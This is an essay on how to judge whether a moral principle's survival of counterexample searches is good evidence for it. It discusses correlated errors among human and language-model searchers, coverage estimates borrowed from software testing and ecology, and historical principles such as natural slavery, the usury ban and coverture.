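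Searchers can also agree because they are good at their work. If a principle has no counterexamples, ten excellent searchers will all report finding none, so their agreement alone is no reason to discount their reports.

We can tell competence from shared error by testing the searchers on questions with known answers and looking at their mistakes. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. Even if their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results will match 82% of the time. Only agreement beyond that suggests shared errors. One measure of it is

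(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models' results match 95% of the time, this measure is 0.13/0.18, or about 0.72. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined it so that two different wrong answers no longer count as agreement. They applied it to 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even after correction for accuracy.

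Hard questions can also produce shared errors in people or models that have nothing else in common. Hossain and colleagues checked for this by using the small models' results to estimate how hard each question was. Adjusting for difficulty left the average correlation among six leading models almost unchanged on one set of questions (0.47) and lowered it from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. But questions that are easy for small models may still mislead large ones, so difficulty may still explain some of the correlation.

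A test of moral searchers would use principles already known to be false. Suppose two searchers each miss the counterexamples to 30 out of 100 such principles. If their misses are independent, both should miss on about nine. Surviving both searches would then multiply the odds that a principle is true by 11, compared with 3.3 for surviving one. If both miss on 25, surviving both searches would multiply the odds by only 4.

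The organisers could then show both searchers the counterexamples they missed. If they accept a case at once, they had the right judgment but had not thought of it, and a searcher with different habits might have found it. If both reject a widely accepted case, they may have thought of it and dismissed it, and adding searchers who judge cases the same way won't help.

### How alike moral searchers are

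Philosophers who search for counterexamples have often read the same books and learned from the same famous cases. They also have similar incentives, because a case that resembles a well-known one is easier to explain to journal referees. Tests of AI also draw on well-known cases. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) uses 100 scenarios, some of them based on the work of Peter Singer and of Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson, who made the trolley problem famous.

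Language models are trained on the same famous cases that philosophers know, and different companies' models learn from much of the same text. Companies then train the models further to give answers that people like, which may make them all less likely to propose disturbing cases. A team that combines philosophers with language models may therefore be less varied than it looks.

Nobody seems to have measured how often different models find or miss the same moral counterexamples. Drucker and Mahowald came closest, because some of their chains alternated between models from three companies, but they did not report how much the models' cases overlapped.

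Research on creative writing gives some idea of what to expect. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked each of 15 models 50 times for a metaphor about time. About 80% of the answers compared time to a river. The rest were more varied and included a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and there were no answers from people for comparison. If moral cases follow the same pattern, most models will start with the slavery contract, but a few of their answers will be more original.

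The evidence on whether models share a moral outlook is mixed. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) found that GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini models had very similar priorities, usually choosing care and fairness over loyalty and sanctity. Searchers with these priorities might all overlook a counterexample in which the wrong is a betrayal. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found consistent differences between companies' models, though its sample was small. Even models with the same priorities could think of different cases.

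### Finding searchers who differ

Adding one weak searcher who thinks differently can strengthen the evidence more than adding any number of strong searchers who think like the existing ones. Suppose an eleventh searcher joins the ten with the shared blind spot. She has a 70% chance of missing a counterexample, whether or not it lies in the others' blind spot. The chance that everyone misses an existing counterexample falls from 20% to 14%, so the principle's survival now multiplies the odds that it is true by about 7. Adding a thousand more searchers like the original ten would have left that factor at 5.

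Hossain and colleagues found some support for mixing strong and weak models. The errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open models. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so as searchers they would probably propose many bad counterexamples for the judges to reject.

The difference has to affect what the searchers overlook. In a follow-up to the 1986 experiment, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor changes in programmers' working conditions would not do much to reduce shared failures. Several cheap ways of varying a language model look similarly weak:

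- **Running it again.** *Discerning What Matters* (2025) collected five answers from each model to each moral vignette, but they were so alike that the researchers used only the first.
- **Changing the language.** Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, tested 13 models in six languages. The models' verdicts changed with the language, but utilitarian reasoning dominated in five of the six.
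- **Giving it a persona.** Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025), in *Can Machines Philosophize?*, had a model impersonate over 500 physicists and philosophers. Its average views on whether science describes reality were close to theirs, but the imitations were more consistent than the real people, whose odd combinations of beliefs may be just what leads them to unusual cases.

People may be a better source of variety. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, while earlier research on human forecasters typically found between 0.1 and 0.3. People trained in Confucian or Islamic ethics, or who have worked under harsh contracts, might find counterexamples to the consent principle that analytic philosophers miss. We would have to test this, since people from different traditions may still have read the same famous cases.

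Different methods can also lead to different cases. A template can produce combinations of features that a person might not think of, and court records supplied Wackenheim's case. A historian might suggest the emigrants who signed away years of labour in exchange for passage to America, and whose masters could sell the contract to a stranger. A reader of fiction might suggest Antonio in *The Merchant of Venice*, who agrees that Shylock may cut off a pound of his flesh if he doesn't repay a loan.

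Formal derivation starts from the principle itself. The consent principle implies that if everyone affected by an act has validly consented to it, the act cannot wrong them, whatever else is true of the situation. A searcher can list what else might matter, such as whether a better option was available, and arrive at the case of the roofer and the spare harness without having seen a similar one.

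Organisers can also reward unusual finds. Suppose they pay $1,000 for each accepted counterexample and divide it equally among everyone who submitted it independently. If ten people submit the slavery contract, each gets $100. If a searcher has a stranger idea that nobody else is likely to submit, and it has a 20% chance of being accepted, the expected reward is $200. Searchers may then submit bizarre cases that confuse the judges, so the judges should not know how rare a case is when they decide whether to accept it.

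Asking a language model for more cases may be enough. Of the 37 comparisons that Schaeffer and colleagues identified, 26 appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors instead of one. Most of those answers came from five of the 15 models, so this may not work for every model.

Searchers who produce a varied set of cases may still not be independent. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models' answers to open-ended questions with the models' errors on ten unrelated sets of tests. Pairs of models whose answers differed most in meaning shared about as many errors as pairs whose answers differed least. A measure based on how well a program could compress two models' answers together was a better predictor of shared errors. The most different pairs by that measure shared about half as many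 errors beyond chance as the most similar pairs. Organisers should therefore check how often their searchers miss the same known counterexamples, even if the searchers' own cases look very different.

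## Measuring how much of the space of moral cases was searched

Even searchers with very different habits can miss the same part of the range of cases, so it would help to know how much of that range a search has covered. This is easy to measure for a program that adds two single-digit numbers. There are 100 possible inputs, so a tester who has tried 90 of them has 90% coverage. Moral cases are much harder to count because nobody has a list of them. They also lack clear boundaries, since we could count two operations that leave scars of different lengths as one case or two. And they have no agreed probabilities, so we can't say whether slavery contracts make up a thousandth or a billionth of all cases of consent.

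Testers of large programs have a milder version of this problem. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) explains that they often rely on statistical estimates because nobody can work out in general which parts of a real program an input can reach. Some of these estimation methods come from ecology, where researchers can't count every insect in a rainforest.

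### Counting combinations of features

The most direct approach is to list the features that might matter morally and count how many combinations of them the search has tried. The OffTheRails scenarios, for example, cover all eight combinations of their three two-valued features. Longer lists soon produce too many combinations to try. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives the example of a device with 20 settings that can each take 10 values, which makes 10^20 combinations.

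Testers therefore often settle for pairwise coverage, where every pair of values appears together in at least one test. Each test covers many pairs, so 180 tests are enough for that device. Pairwise testing works well when a failure depends on only one or two settings. For example, it would catch a fault that makes a microwave oven fail whenever the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes. Kuhn and colleagues report that pairwise testing could have caught 97% of the faults behind 109 recalls of medical devices. It would have done less well on early versions of a web browser and a web server, where one or two conditions were enough to trigger just over 70% of failures and no failure needed more than six conditions.

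Pairwise coverage can miss a moral counterexample that depends on three features. Take the roofer who freely accepts a job without a safety harness. Suppose the judges would say that the firm wrongs him only if the danger is serious, there is a spare harness in the van, and he asks for it before agreeing to work without it. A searcher tries these four cases:

| Case | Danger | Spare harness in the van | Roofer asks for one |
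|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Serious | Yes | No |
| 2 | Serious | No | Yes |
| 3 | Slight | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Slight | No | No |

The table contains every pair of values, so its pairwise coverage is complete, but it omits the one case that refutes the consent principle.

NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends testing combinations of four to six values for this reason, but even that may not be enough. *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020) reports a study of train-control software with deliberately inserted faults. Tests covering all pairs of values exposed 52% of the faults on average, all triples 57% and all sets of four 60%. The researchers suspected that the tests missed so many faults because they ignored timing. Moral cases often depend on timing too. The man in the slavery contract agrees first and wants to leave ten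 years later. A grid that records only whether he has agreed and whether he has ever been unwilling would put him in the same cell as a man who refused at first and later agreed.

Even a very large search can cover only a small fraction of the possible combinations of values. Zhang and colleagues tested the written rules that AI companies set for their models, using 150,000 random pairs drawn from a list of 3,307 values. That list allows about 5.5 million pairs, so they covered at most 2.7% of them. It also allows about 6 billion triples, which they did not try to cover.

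Other projects measure coverage by the rules they test. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses 678 test items that cover all 35 articles of a constitution for an AI model, or about 19 items per article. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* splits Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable statements and OpenAI's Model Spec into 197, and has an AI agent write adversarial scenarios to test them. But a search that tests all 205 statements can still leave most of their 20,910 possible pairs untested. These projects also measure whether models follow the rules, not whether the rules are correct. Sonnet 4 violated Anthropic's constitution in 15.0% of tests and Sonnet 4.6 in 2.0%, but a model that followed a mistaken rule would get a perfect score.

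The number of test items is, by itself, weak evidence of coverage. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a set of more than 84,000 samples built from 23 dilemmas. Filtering can also leave gaps in an initially complete grid. The filter in *Me, Myself, and π* removes a combination of features entirely if the AI judges agree about every dilemma that has it.

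### Drawing cases at random

If we could draw cases at random, we would not need to list their features. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a simple rule for this kind of sample. If there have been no complications in n operations, and n is more than 30, the true complication rate could still be as high as 3/n, with 95% confidence. The rule works because a complication with probability p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of not appearing in n operations, and this chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. Similarly, if judges accept no counterexample in 1,000 random cases, and they would have recognised any that was there, the principle probably fails in fewer than 0.3% of cases.

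This limit applies only to cases from the same source. Suppose the 1,000 cases come from a collection in which consent is irrevocable only 1% of the time, so about ten of them involve it. If the principle holds in all ten, it could still fail in up to 26% of such cases. To lower that limit to 1%, the searcher would need about 300 such cases.

Zhang and colleagues' results show how much the source of the scenarios can matter. They tested five OpenAI models on 1,000 scenarios drawn at random from their whole collection, and the AI judges faulted all five models' answers in 1.1% of them. When they drew the 1,000 from scenarios on which OpenAI's models disagreed strongly, the figure was 5.1%. The models and the rules were the same both times, so the difference came from the choice of scenarios.

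A tester can correct for an unrepresentative source if she knows how unrepresentative it is. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) does this by giving less weight to tasks that appear more often in testing than they will in use. The method requires the ratio between the two frequencies. Nobody knows this ratio for moral cases, and it isn't clear what should count as the frequency in use. We could count the situations people face, but a principle meant to hold everywhere also covers situations nobody has faced yet.

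### Estimating how often the next case will be new

The Good–Turing method uses the number of kinds that appear only once in a sample to estimate how much the sample has missed. Suppose a searcher has sorted 500 cases into kinds, and 25 of those kinds contain a single case. If we set each case aside in turn and look for its kind among the other 499, we find no match for 25 of them. The chance that the next case will be of a new kind is therefore about 25/500, or 5%.

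In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied this to fuzzing, in which one program feeds another a stream of random inputs to see whether it crashes. A "kind" here is a path, roughly the sequence of steps the program takes in response to an input. Böhme ran a popular fuzzer on a program that reads image files. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the chance that the next input would reveal a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, it was about 0.8 in a million. Since a new kind of crash would be a new path, the chance that the next input would cause one was no higher than these figures.

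A related formula estimates how many kinds remain unseen. If f₁ kinds have appeared once and f₂ have appeared twice, the number unseen is about

f₁² / (2f₂)

If 10 kinds in the searcher's collection had appeared exactly twice, the estimate would be about 31 unseen kinds. The estimate can be rough. After 12 hours, Böhme's fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, and the estimated total was about 6,400. After a week, it had found 5,392, and the estimated total was 5,408.

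Böhme notes that all of these claims hold only for inputs the fuzzer can produce. If it can't produce a certain type of file, its results will never show that the type is missing. The fuzzer also adapts to what it finds, which can make forecasts inaccurate. Ten minutes into one run, it had executed 70.5% of the program's statements. The forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, but the actual figure was 83.3%. Coverage could jump in the same way in an adaptive search for moral counterexamples when somebody has a new idea, such as irrevocable consent, after a long run of familiar kinds of cases.

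The result also depends on how finely the searcher sorts the cases. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) points out that counting paraphrases as separate items increases the number that appear only once, which raises the estimate. A searcher who counts a slavery contract paid in gold and one paid in land as different kinds will seem to have much more left to find than one who puts everything under "contracts". Li and colleagues suggest a more useful test, which counts a failure as new if the fixes already in place would not have prevented it. Similarly, we could call a moral case new in kind if none of the defenders' existing replies would deal with it.

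Five hundred cases is also a small sample for this purpose. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes an error bound that holds however common or rare the kinds are. With 500 cases and 95% confidence, the error could be as large as 23 percentage points, so the chance that the next case is of a new kind could be as high as 28%. Reducing the bound to five points would take more than 10,000 cases. The real error will often be smaller than the bound.

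If testers check the estimate after every case and stop when it looks good, it may look good only by chance. Li and colleagues designed a method that remains valid however often the tester checks. In it, an imaginary gambler repeatedly bets that the chance of a new kind of failure has fallen below a chosen level. She gains money whenever a test produces no new kind of failure and loses money whenever one does. Once she has 20 times her original stake, the tester can stop with 95% confidence that the chance is below that level.

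Li and colleagues tried the method on about 5,000 sessions in which AI agents wrote software, which contained 538 kinds of failure. At first, about 15% of sessions produced a new kind of failure. It took an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that this rate had dropped below 10%. If moral counterexamples also come in hundreds of rare kinds, a search may need to cover thousands of cases before its failure to find new ones means much. They add that no method based on sampling can put an upper limit on the harm from unseen failures, because a failure too rare to appear in the sample may be enormously damaging. A principle that was right about every ordinary agreement and wrong only about enslavement would have a rare but very harmful exception like this.

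### Comparing what two searchers find

Capture–recapture estimates a total from the overlap between two searches. Biologists can estimate how many animals live in a forest by catching some, tagging them, letting them go, and seeing what share of a second catch has tags. Suppose one searcher finds 30 kinds of case that bear on a principle, another finds 24, and 18 kinds are on both lists. The second searcher found 18 of the first one's 30, or 60%. If she also found 60% of all the kinds that exist, the total is 24/0.6, or 40. Together they have found 36, so about four remain.

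The calculation assumes that the searchers work independently. If there are another 20 kinds that neither of them would ever think of, their results will be the same, and the estimate will still be 40 when the true number is 60. Searchers who specialise in different areas make the estimate too high. If one looked mainly at medicine and the other mainly at employment, they might both find only six of the same kinds, and the estimate would rise to 120.

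Software engineers have had the same trouble. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, they began using the method in 1992 to estimate how many faults remained after several people had inspected a document. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors no version of the method was accurate enough, and that the estimates were substantially too low. *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture-recapture model* (2006) proposes a way to allow for inspectors who tend to find the same errors. But no correction can count the kinds of case that every searcher is certain to miss, because they never appear in the data.

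Capture–recapture is therefore better at showing that a search is incomplete than at showing that it is complete. If two similar searchers find few of the same kinds of case, many kinds probably remain unfound. If they find mostly the same kinds, they may have found nearly everything, or they may only think alike.

### Planting principles that are known to fail

Besides estimating what a search has left out, we can test the searcher, as Fluri and colleagues tested AI attackers on schemes already known to be weak. If we mix 20 principles known to be false in with the ones we want to learn about, and she refutes 17 of the 20, our best estimate of her detection rate is 85%.

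Twenty is a small sample, however, and the 95% range for her detection rate runs from about 62% to 97%. If she never rejects a true principle, surviving her search multiplies the odds that a principle is true by about 6.7, but the factor could be anywhere from 2.6 to 31. A principle that started with a 20% chance of being true would end up at about 62%, with a range from 40% to 89%. If she refuted 85 out of 100 false principles, the range for her detection rate would narrow to roughly 76% to 91%.

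A searcher may also remember a famous counterexample instead of finding one by searching. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study that avoided trolley and lifeboat problems because they were probably in language models' training data. Similarly, a model that refutes "always return what you owe" with a story about a weapon and a madman has shown only that it knows Plato's example. The planted principles should therefore be new. For example, an author could write "A person who finds lost property, advertises it for a year and gets no reply wrongs nobody by keeping it," with a counterexample in mind in which the finder knows that the owner is in a coma. Before using the principle, the organisers should check that the judges accept this counterexample, since otherwise a searcher who finds it will get no credit.

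Another problem with such tests, which new principles do not solve, is that known flaws may be easier to find than unknown ones. A person who plants a flaw has to think of it first, whereas any flaws left in a long-surviving principle are ones that people have missed. The detection rate for planted flaws therefore probably overstates how well a searcher would find flaws in old principles, but a low rate can still show that a search was weak. A searcher who refutes only 5 of 20 principles with planted flaws is unlikely to do better on a principle that has puzzled philosophers for a century.

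### Features that nobody has thought of

The philosopher of science Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly accepted a theory because it was better than every rival they could think of, and that later scientists then thought of rivals that the original evidence supported just as well. He calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. Charles Darwin, for example, believed that the parts of a parent's body produce particles that pass its traits on to its offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parents and offspring might be alike because both develop from the same hereditary material. Mizrahi's argument about unconceived objections applies Stanford's idea to philosophy.

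A search for counterexamples may miss a feature of cases because nobody has thought of it. A grid has no column for such a feature, so even complete coverage of the grid doesn't show whether the search included cases that have it. Planted principles don't show this either, because nobody can plant a flaw that depends on a feature they have never thought of.

The available options may have been a feature of this sort. Most trolley problems offer two choices, and philosophers varied who was on the tracks and how they would die, but not the number of choices. Choi and colleagues describe a 2013 study by Di Nucci that added a third option, letting the person at the switch sacrifice himself. People then became much less willing to divert the trolley in the standard case. A searcher who had tried every combination of the usual features would have missed this effect.

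Real cases have the advantage that a random sample of them can reveal an unlisted feature, provided that the feature occurs in the source. A court record or a complaint to a hospital contains details that nobody included for the sake of a philosophical argument, and one of them may matter. The judges may react to it before anyone can say what it is. If they find that somebody was wronged in a case that looks harmless on every listed feature, the list is probably incomplete.

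We can also estimate how often a counterexample depends on a feature missing from the list. If six of 40 accepted counterexamples to other moral principles do, the estimate is 15%. That is probably too low, because whoever wrote the list had read many of those counterexamples. A fairer test would be to publish the list now and check it against the counterexamples that philosophers publish over the next five years.

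### Whether impossible cases count

The size of the space also depends on which imaginary cases we allow. Most philosophers use cases that could happen, at least in principle. *Must Hypothetical Counterexamples Be Possible?* argues that counterexamples need not be possible. One of its examples is the utility monster, a creature that gets so much more happiness out of everything than we do that utilitarianism would require us to give it all we have. The paper argues that discovering such a creature could not exist would hardly weaken the objection, because the objection is that utilitarianism treats the wrong sort of thing as a decisive reason. Likewise, a theory that allowed anyone who saw a square circle to torture a child would be false, even though square circles are impossible.

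This is convincing for principles that are supposed to explain why acts are right or wrong. If consent is what makes surgery harmless, it should have the same effect in a strange world as in ours, unless something else in that world interferes. A principle that serves only as a guide does not have to hold in strange worlds, because nobody will need guidance about cases such as utility monsters.

The paper goes further and suggests that no general moral principle would be safe, because a critic could imagine a "deontology monster", a creature that is morally obliged to lie or to violate rights. If such creatures count as counterexamples, every principle fails immediately. But the critic has stipulated what the creature is obliged to do, so the judges can't decide for themselves whether its actions are wrong. A defender of "lying is always wrong" can fairly reply that the critic has assumed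 the principle is false. We can include impossible cases in the search and still exclude those that stipulate the moral verdict.

People's verdicts on fantastic cases that pass this test may still be unreliable. Suppose a man agrees to a year's work in a mine, and a machine then makes an exact copy of him, who remembers signing the contract. Does the mine's owner wrong the copy by holding him to it? The case tests whether a person can be bound only by his own consent or also by the consent of someone whose memories he shares. But we have no experience of copied people, and different judges may picture the case differently.

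A searcher can often find a more ordinary case that raises the opposite half of the question. For example, a miner who lost his memory in an accident is the same man who signed, but he doesn't remember signing. If the judges have a clear view about him, the searcher learns something about memory and consent without the machine. Where no ordinary case will do, the organisers could report results for realistic and fantastic cases separately, so that readers who distrust the fantastic ones can ignore them. They should also keep fantastic cases out of any random sample or Good–Turing estimate, because it makes no sense to ask how often such cases occur.

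### Two measures applied to the consent principle

Feature grids and planted principles suit moral principles best, because neither requires us to know how common each kind of case is. Suppose searchers building a grid for the consent principle agree on ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the person can withdraw, whether he later wants to, whether the harm is serious, and whether the other party could easily have offered something better. These features give 1,024 complete combinations and 960 ways to set any three of them.

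The medical ethicists who looked only at hospital cases, where patients can withdraw, can't have covered any of the 144 three-feature combinations in which withdrawal is impossible, but they may have covered all of the other 816. If so, they could report 85% coverage without having looked at any case like the slavery contract. A list of the missing combinations would be much more informative than the percentage, because readers would see that withdrawal is impossible in all of them.

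By Kuhn and colleagues' rough rule, about two dozen well-chosen cases would be enough to fill the gaps and cover all 960 combinations. The searchers should write several stories for each case, in case the judges react to some detail of one story. They should also list any combinations they exclude as outside the principle, such as those in which the person has already withdrawn his consent, so that a defender can't quietly exclude awkward cases.

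For the second measure, the organisers write 20 new principles about consent, each with a flaw they know about, and mix the real principle in with them. One might be "An act wrongs no competent adult who knew about it beforehand and raised no objection", which fails if the person had no way to object. Ten of the flaws appear when one or two features are present, and the other ten appear only when three are present.

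Suppose the searcher refutes all ten of the easier principles and seven of the ten harder ones. Her overall detection rate is again 85%, but her rate for the harder ones is 70%, with a range from 35% to 93%. Suppose the judges also side with the buyer in the slavery contract and reject her other cases, so the consent principle survives. If the principle has a counterexample, it is probably hard to find, so 70% is the better figure. If the search produces no false alarms, our belief in the principle would rise from 20% to about 45%, compared with 62% if we used the overall rate.

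The organisers can also check the three planted principles she missed against the grid. If all three fail only when consent is irrevocable, and the grid shows that she wrote few cases of that kind, they can ask her to write more of them.

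## Moral principles that survived for centuries and were then rejected

Some moral principles survived for about a thousand years before most people gave them up. Nobody can run an experiment that long, but we can use these cases to ask how strong the principles' survival was as evidence while it lasted.

### Natural slavery

In *The Politics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle argued that some people are slaves by nature. He thought they could follow reasoning but could not reason for themselves, so it was right for someone else to own them, and better for them too.

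Aristotle knew that some people thought slavery was unnatural and unjust because only law makes one man a slave and another free. He also knew that many jurists attacked the custom that prisoners of war belong to whoever captures them. He even considered what looks like a counterexample, a nobleman whose enemies capture him in an unjust war and sell him.

Aristotle agreed that such a man does not deserve slavery, but replied that the man is a slave only by law, whereas his own claim was about slaves by nature. That reply is fair, but Aristotle also admitted that nobody can see the quality of a soul, and that some slaves have the souls of free men. Since he gave no reliable way to identify natural slaves, his critics could not produce a case that would refute him. If they pointed to an obviously capable slave, a defender could agree that this one was not a natural slave and still believe that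 others were. Defenders of the consent principle can use the word "competent" in the same way.

Free men, many of whom owned slaves, judged these objections without asking slaves for their view. Aristotle wrote that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave on their own.

Christian theologians later defended slavery mainly on other grounds, such as Roman law and St Paul's instruction that slaves should obey their masters. *Experience and the Development of Moral Doctrine* (1999), by John Noonan, an American judge and historian of Catholic teaching, describes how little attention they gave the subject. In the eighteenth century Alphonsus Liguori, a leading moral theologian, discussed only one question about it, whether slaves captured in a just war may escape. As late as 1866 the Holy Office, the Vatican body responsible for doctrine, ruled that buying and selling slaves was not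 contrary to natural law. Pope Leo XIII condemned slavery outright in 1890. By then many governments had abolished it under pressure from Quakers and other campaigners, whom the theologians had not chosen.

### The ban on interest

The medieval church taught that any profit on a loan is wrong, however low the rate and however rich the borrower, and that even hoping for a profit is a sin. According to Noonan's article *Authority, Usury and Contraception* (1966), three general councils condemned the practice between 1139 and the early fourteenth century, and around 1450 every bishop and theologian whose views we know agreed with them.

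In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas argued against charging interest on loans in the *Summa Theologica*. He reasoned that we use some things by using them up. A man who sells wine can't charge once for the wine and again for drinking it. We use money by spending it, so a lender who wants the full sum back and a fee for its use is also charging twice. A landlord can charge rent because a tenant can live in a house and then return it.

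Aquinas answered seven objections to his view. One was that a man may charge for lending a silver cup, so he should be able to charge for lending silver coins. Aquinas replied that drinking from a cup doesn't use it up, and he suggested that coins lent only for display might be an exception. Another objection was that the borrower agrees to pay, which is close to an appeal to the consent principle. Aquinas answered that the borrower doesn't agree freely, because he needs the money and the owner won't lend it on other terms.

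That answer fits a starving farmer much better than a merchant who borrows to buy a second ship. Such merchants were not unusual. When Bernardino of Siena preached against usury in 1425, people told him that their city could not exist without it. He called this blasphemy, because God would not have commanded the impossible. The theologians who judged such objections had little freedom to accept them, because the Council of Vienne had decreed that anyone who persistently denied that usury is a sin should be punished as a heretic.

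From the sixteenth century on, theologians approved one exception after another to the ban on interest. They let an investor combine a partnership with insurance against losses, which works much like a loan at interest. They let lenders claim the profit they could have made elsewhere, which Aquinas had ruled out. By the end of the seventeenth century, some of them accepted the risk of lending as a reason to charge for it. Several popes rejected the new exceptions, and in 1745 Benedict XIV still condemned any gain beyond the sum lent in *Vix pervenit*. But by then the exceptions left little to forbid, and in the nineteenth century Rome told priests not to trouble people who confessed to lending at interest.

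People disagree about whether the church ever gave up the principle. Catholic Answers' *Did the Church Change Its Stance on Usury?* quotes Noonan's statement that one teaching remains unchanged: it is sinful to profit from a loan "without a just title". A just title is an acceptable reason for charging. The teaching may always have been true, but it forbids less each time theologians recognise another just title, so the principle has survived in a repaired form.

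In 1966 Noonan described the ban as a good rule for its time. In medieval villages it protected the poor from exploitation and steered money towards shared ventures, and the church could revise it when the economy changed. That may well be right about the ban as a guide, but as a standard it covered every loan, so it was already false in 1425 if the merchants' loans in Siena wronged nobody. Noonan later took a harsher view. *Development or Reversal?*, a review in First Things of his last book on the subject, reports that he regarded many of the church's changes in moral doctrine as reversals.

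### Wives under their husbands' authority

For centuries English law put a wife under her husband's authority, an arrangement called coverture, and most men who wrote about it thought it right. The jurist William Blackstone wrote the best-known description, reprinted in *William Blackstone on Marriage and Coverture, 1765*. He explained that marriage makes husband and wife one person in law and suspends the wife's separate legal existence. A wife could not sue anyone without her husband's agreement, and by the old law he could beat her in moderation. Blackstone thought that most of these restrictions were "intended for her protection and benefit".

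His own account gives grounds for objecting to coverture. The civil law, a separate legal tradition from Rome, treated spouses as two people who could own separate property, and English church courts let a wife sue in her own name. Coverture was therefore not essential to marriage. When a wife took part in one kind of land transfer, officials had to ask her in private whether she was acting voluntarily. English lawyers evidently suspected that a wife's consent was often not free.

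A century later Mill, in *The Subjection of Women* (1869), replied to the claim that women accepted their position. Women who could publish had protested in growing numbers, and thousands had recently petitioned Parliament for the vote. Many others kept quiet because complaining about a violent husband usually made him more violent. Girls were also taught from their earliest years that submission was part of their nature. Women's silence was therefore poor evidence that they had no complaint.

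Mill was also willing to treat long-established custom as conclusive against him unless he could show that it owed its existence to something other than its soundness, or, as he put it, that "my judge has been tampered with". He argued that men had never compared their rule over women with equality and found it better. In his account, their rule began because men were stronger, and the law then confirmed it. It outlasted other kinds of domination because every man, however poor, had a share in it, and because each wife lived with the person she would have had to resist.

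Parliament began to dismantle coverture with the Married Women's Property Acts of 1870 and 1882, which let wives keep their earnings and own property. The men who had upheld the old rules, or their successors, changed their minds while women still could not vote in parliamentary elections.

### Responsibility and the ability to do otherwise

Another old principle, which mattered mostly to philosophers and theologians, holds that people are morally responsible for an act only if they could have done something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* calls it a standard but not universal assumption of Greek, medieval and early modern thought.

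The principle was especially important in debates about determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Some philosophers argued that if determinism is true, we can never do otherwise and so are never responsible. Their opponents replied that we can do otherwise in the sense that responsibility requires. Vihvelin points out in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* that both sides took the principle for granted. This gave neither side much reason to look for a counterexample.

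Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, gave a counterexample to the principle that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. He reached it by revising an earlier version that had failed, and this kind of revision makes a search adaptive. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* goes through the steps. In the earlier version, Jones has already decided to do something when someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. Jones acts for his own reasons and seems responsible, but he could have defied the threat, so the principle survives.

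Frankfurt therefore replaced the threat with a man called Black, who wants Jones to commit, say, a theft. Black can tell what Jones is about to decide, and will take control of him only if Jones is about to decide against stealing. Jones decides to steal for his own reasons, and Black does nothing. Jones could not have avoided the theft, but Black played no part in it, so Frankfurt concluded that Jones is responsible.

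John Locke had described a similar case in 1690, in which a man happily stays in a room without knowing that somebody has locked the door. Locke wanted to show that a person can act willingly without being free to do anything else. Nearly three centuries passed before Frankfurt used such cases to make a famous objection to the principle about responsibility.

Philosophers still defend the principle, so it has not been rejected if rejection requires unanimity. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* explains a common reply, that Black needs some early sign of what Jones will decide, such as a moment of hesitation. Jones could have given the other sign, so he did have an alternative. Anyone who gives this reply has to explain why being able to hesitate should make someone responsible for a theft. *Frankfurt counter-example defused* also rejects the counterexample. *Responsibility and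 Control* (1982) argues that we can accept Frankfurt's point and still believe that determinism would rule out responsibility.

### Why the principles lasted

These principles lasted for different reasons, and better searchers would have removed only some of them.

| Reason for survival | Example | Would better searchers have helped? | Would different judges have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody had thought of the case | Responsibility and alternatives | Yes | Not much |
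| The people harmed had no say | Slavery, coverture | Not much | Yes |
| The judges had false factual beliefs | Natural slavery | Yes, if the judges accepted their findings | Yes, if they knew the facts |
| The judges had something to lose | Slavery, coverture | Not much | Yes |
| The principle suited earlier circumstances | Interest on loans | Yes, by imagining other economies | Not much |

A searcher can sometimes test false beliefs. For example, someone could have taught a group of supposed natural slaves and shown that they reasoned as well as their masters. But a master who was sure that most slaves could not reason might have treated every successful pupil as an exception.

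People's interests can help to overturn a moral principle as well as preserve it. In his 1999 paper, Noonan concludes that the experience of lenders eventually settled whether charging interest was wrong. Lenders could put their case to sympathetic theologians, while slaves had to rely on other people to speak for them. The ban on interest may therefore have been rejected partly because lenders had the theologians' attention.

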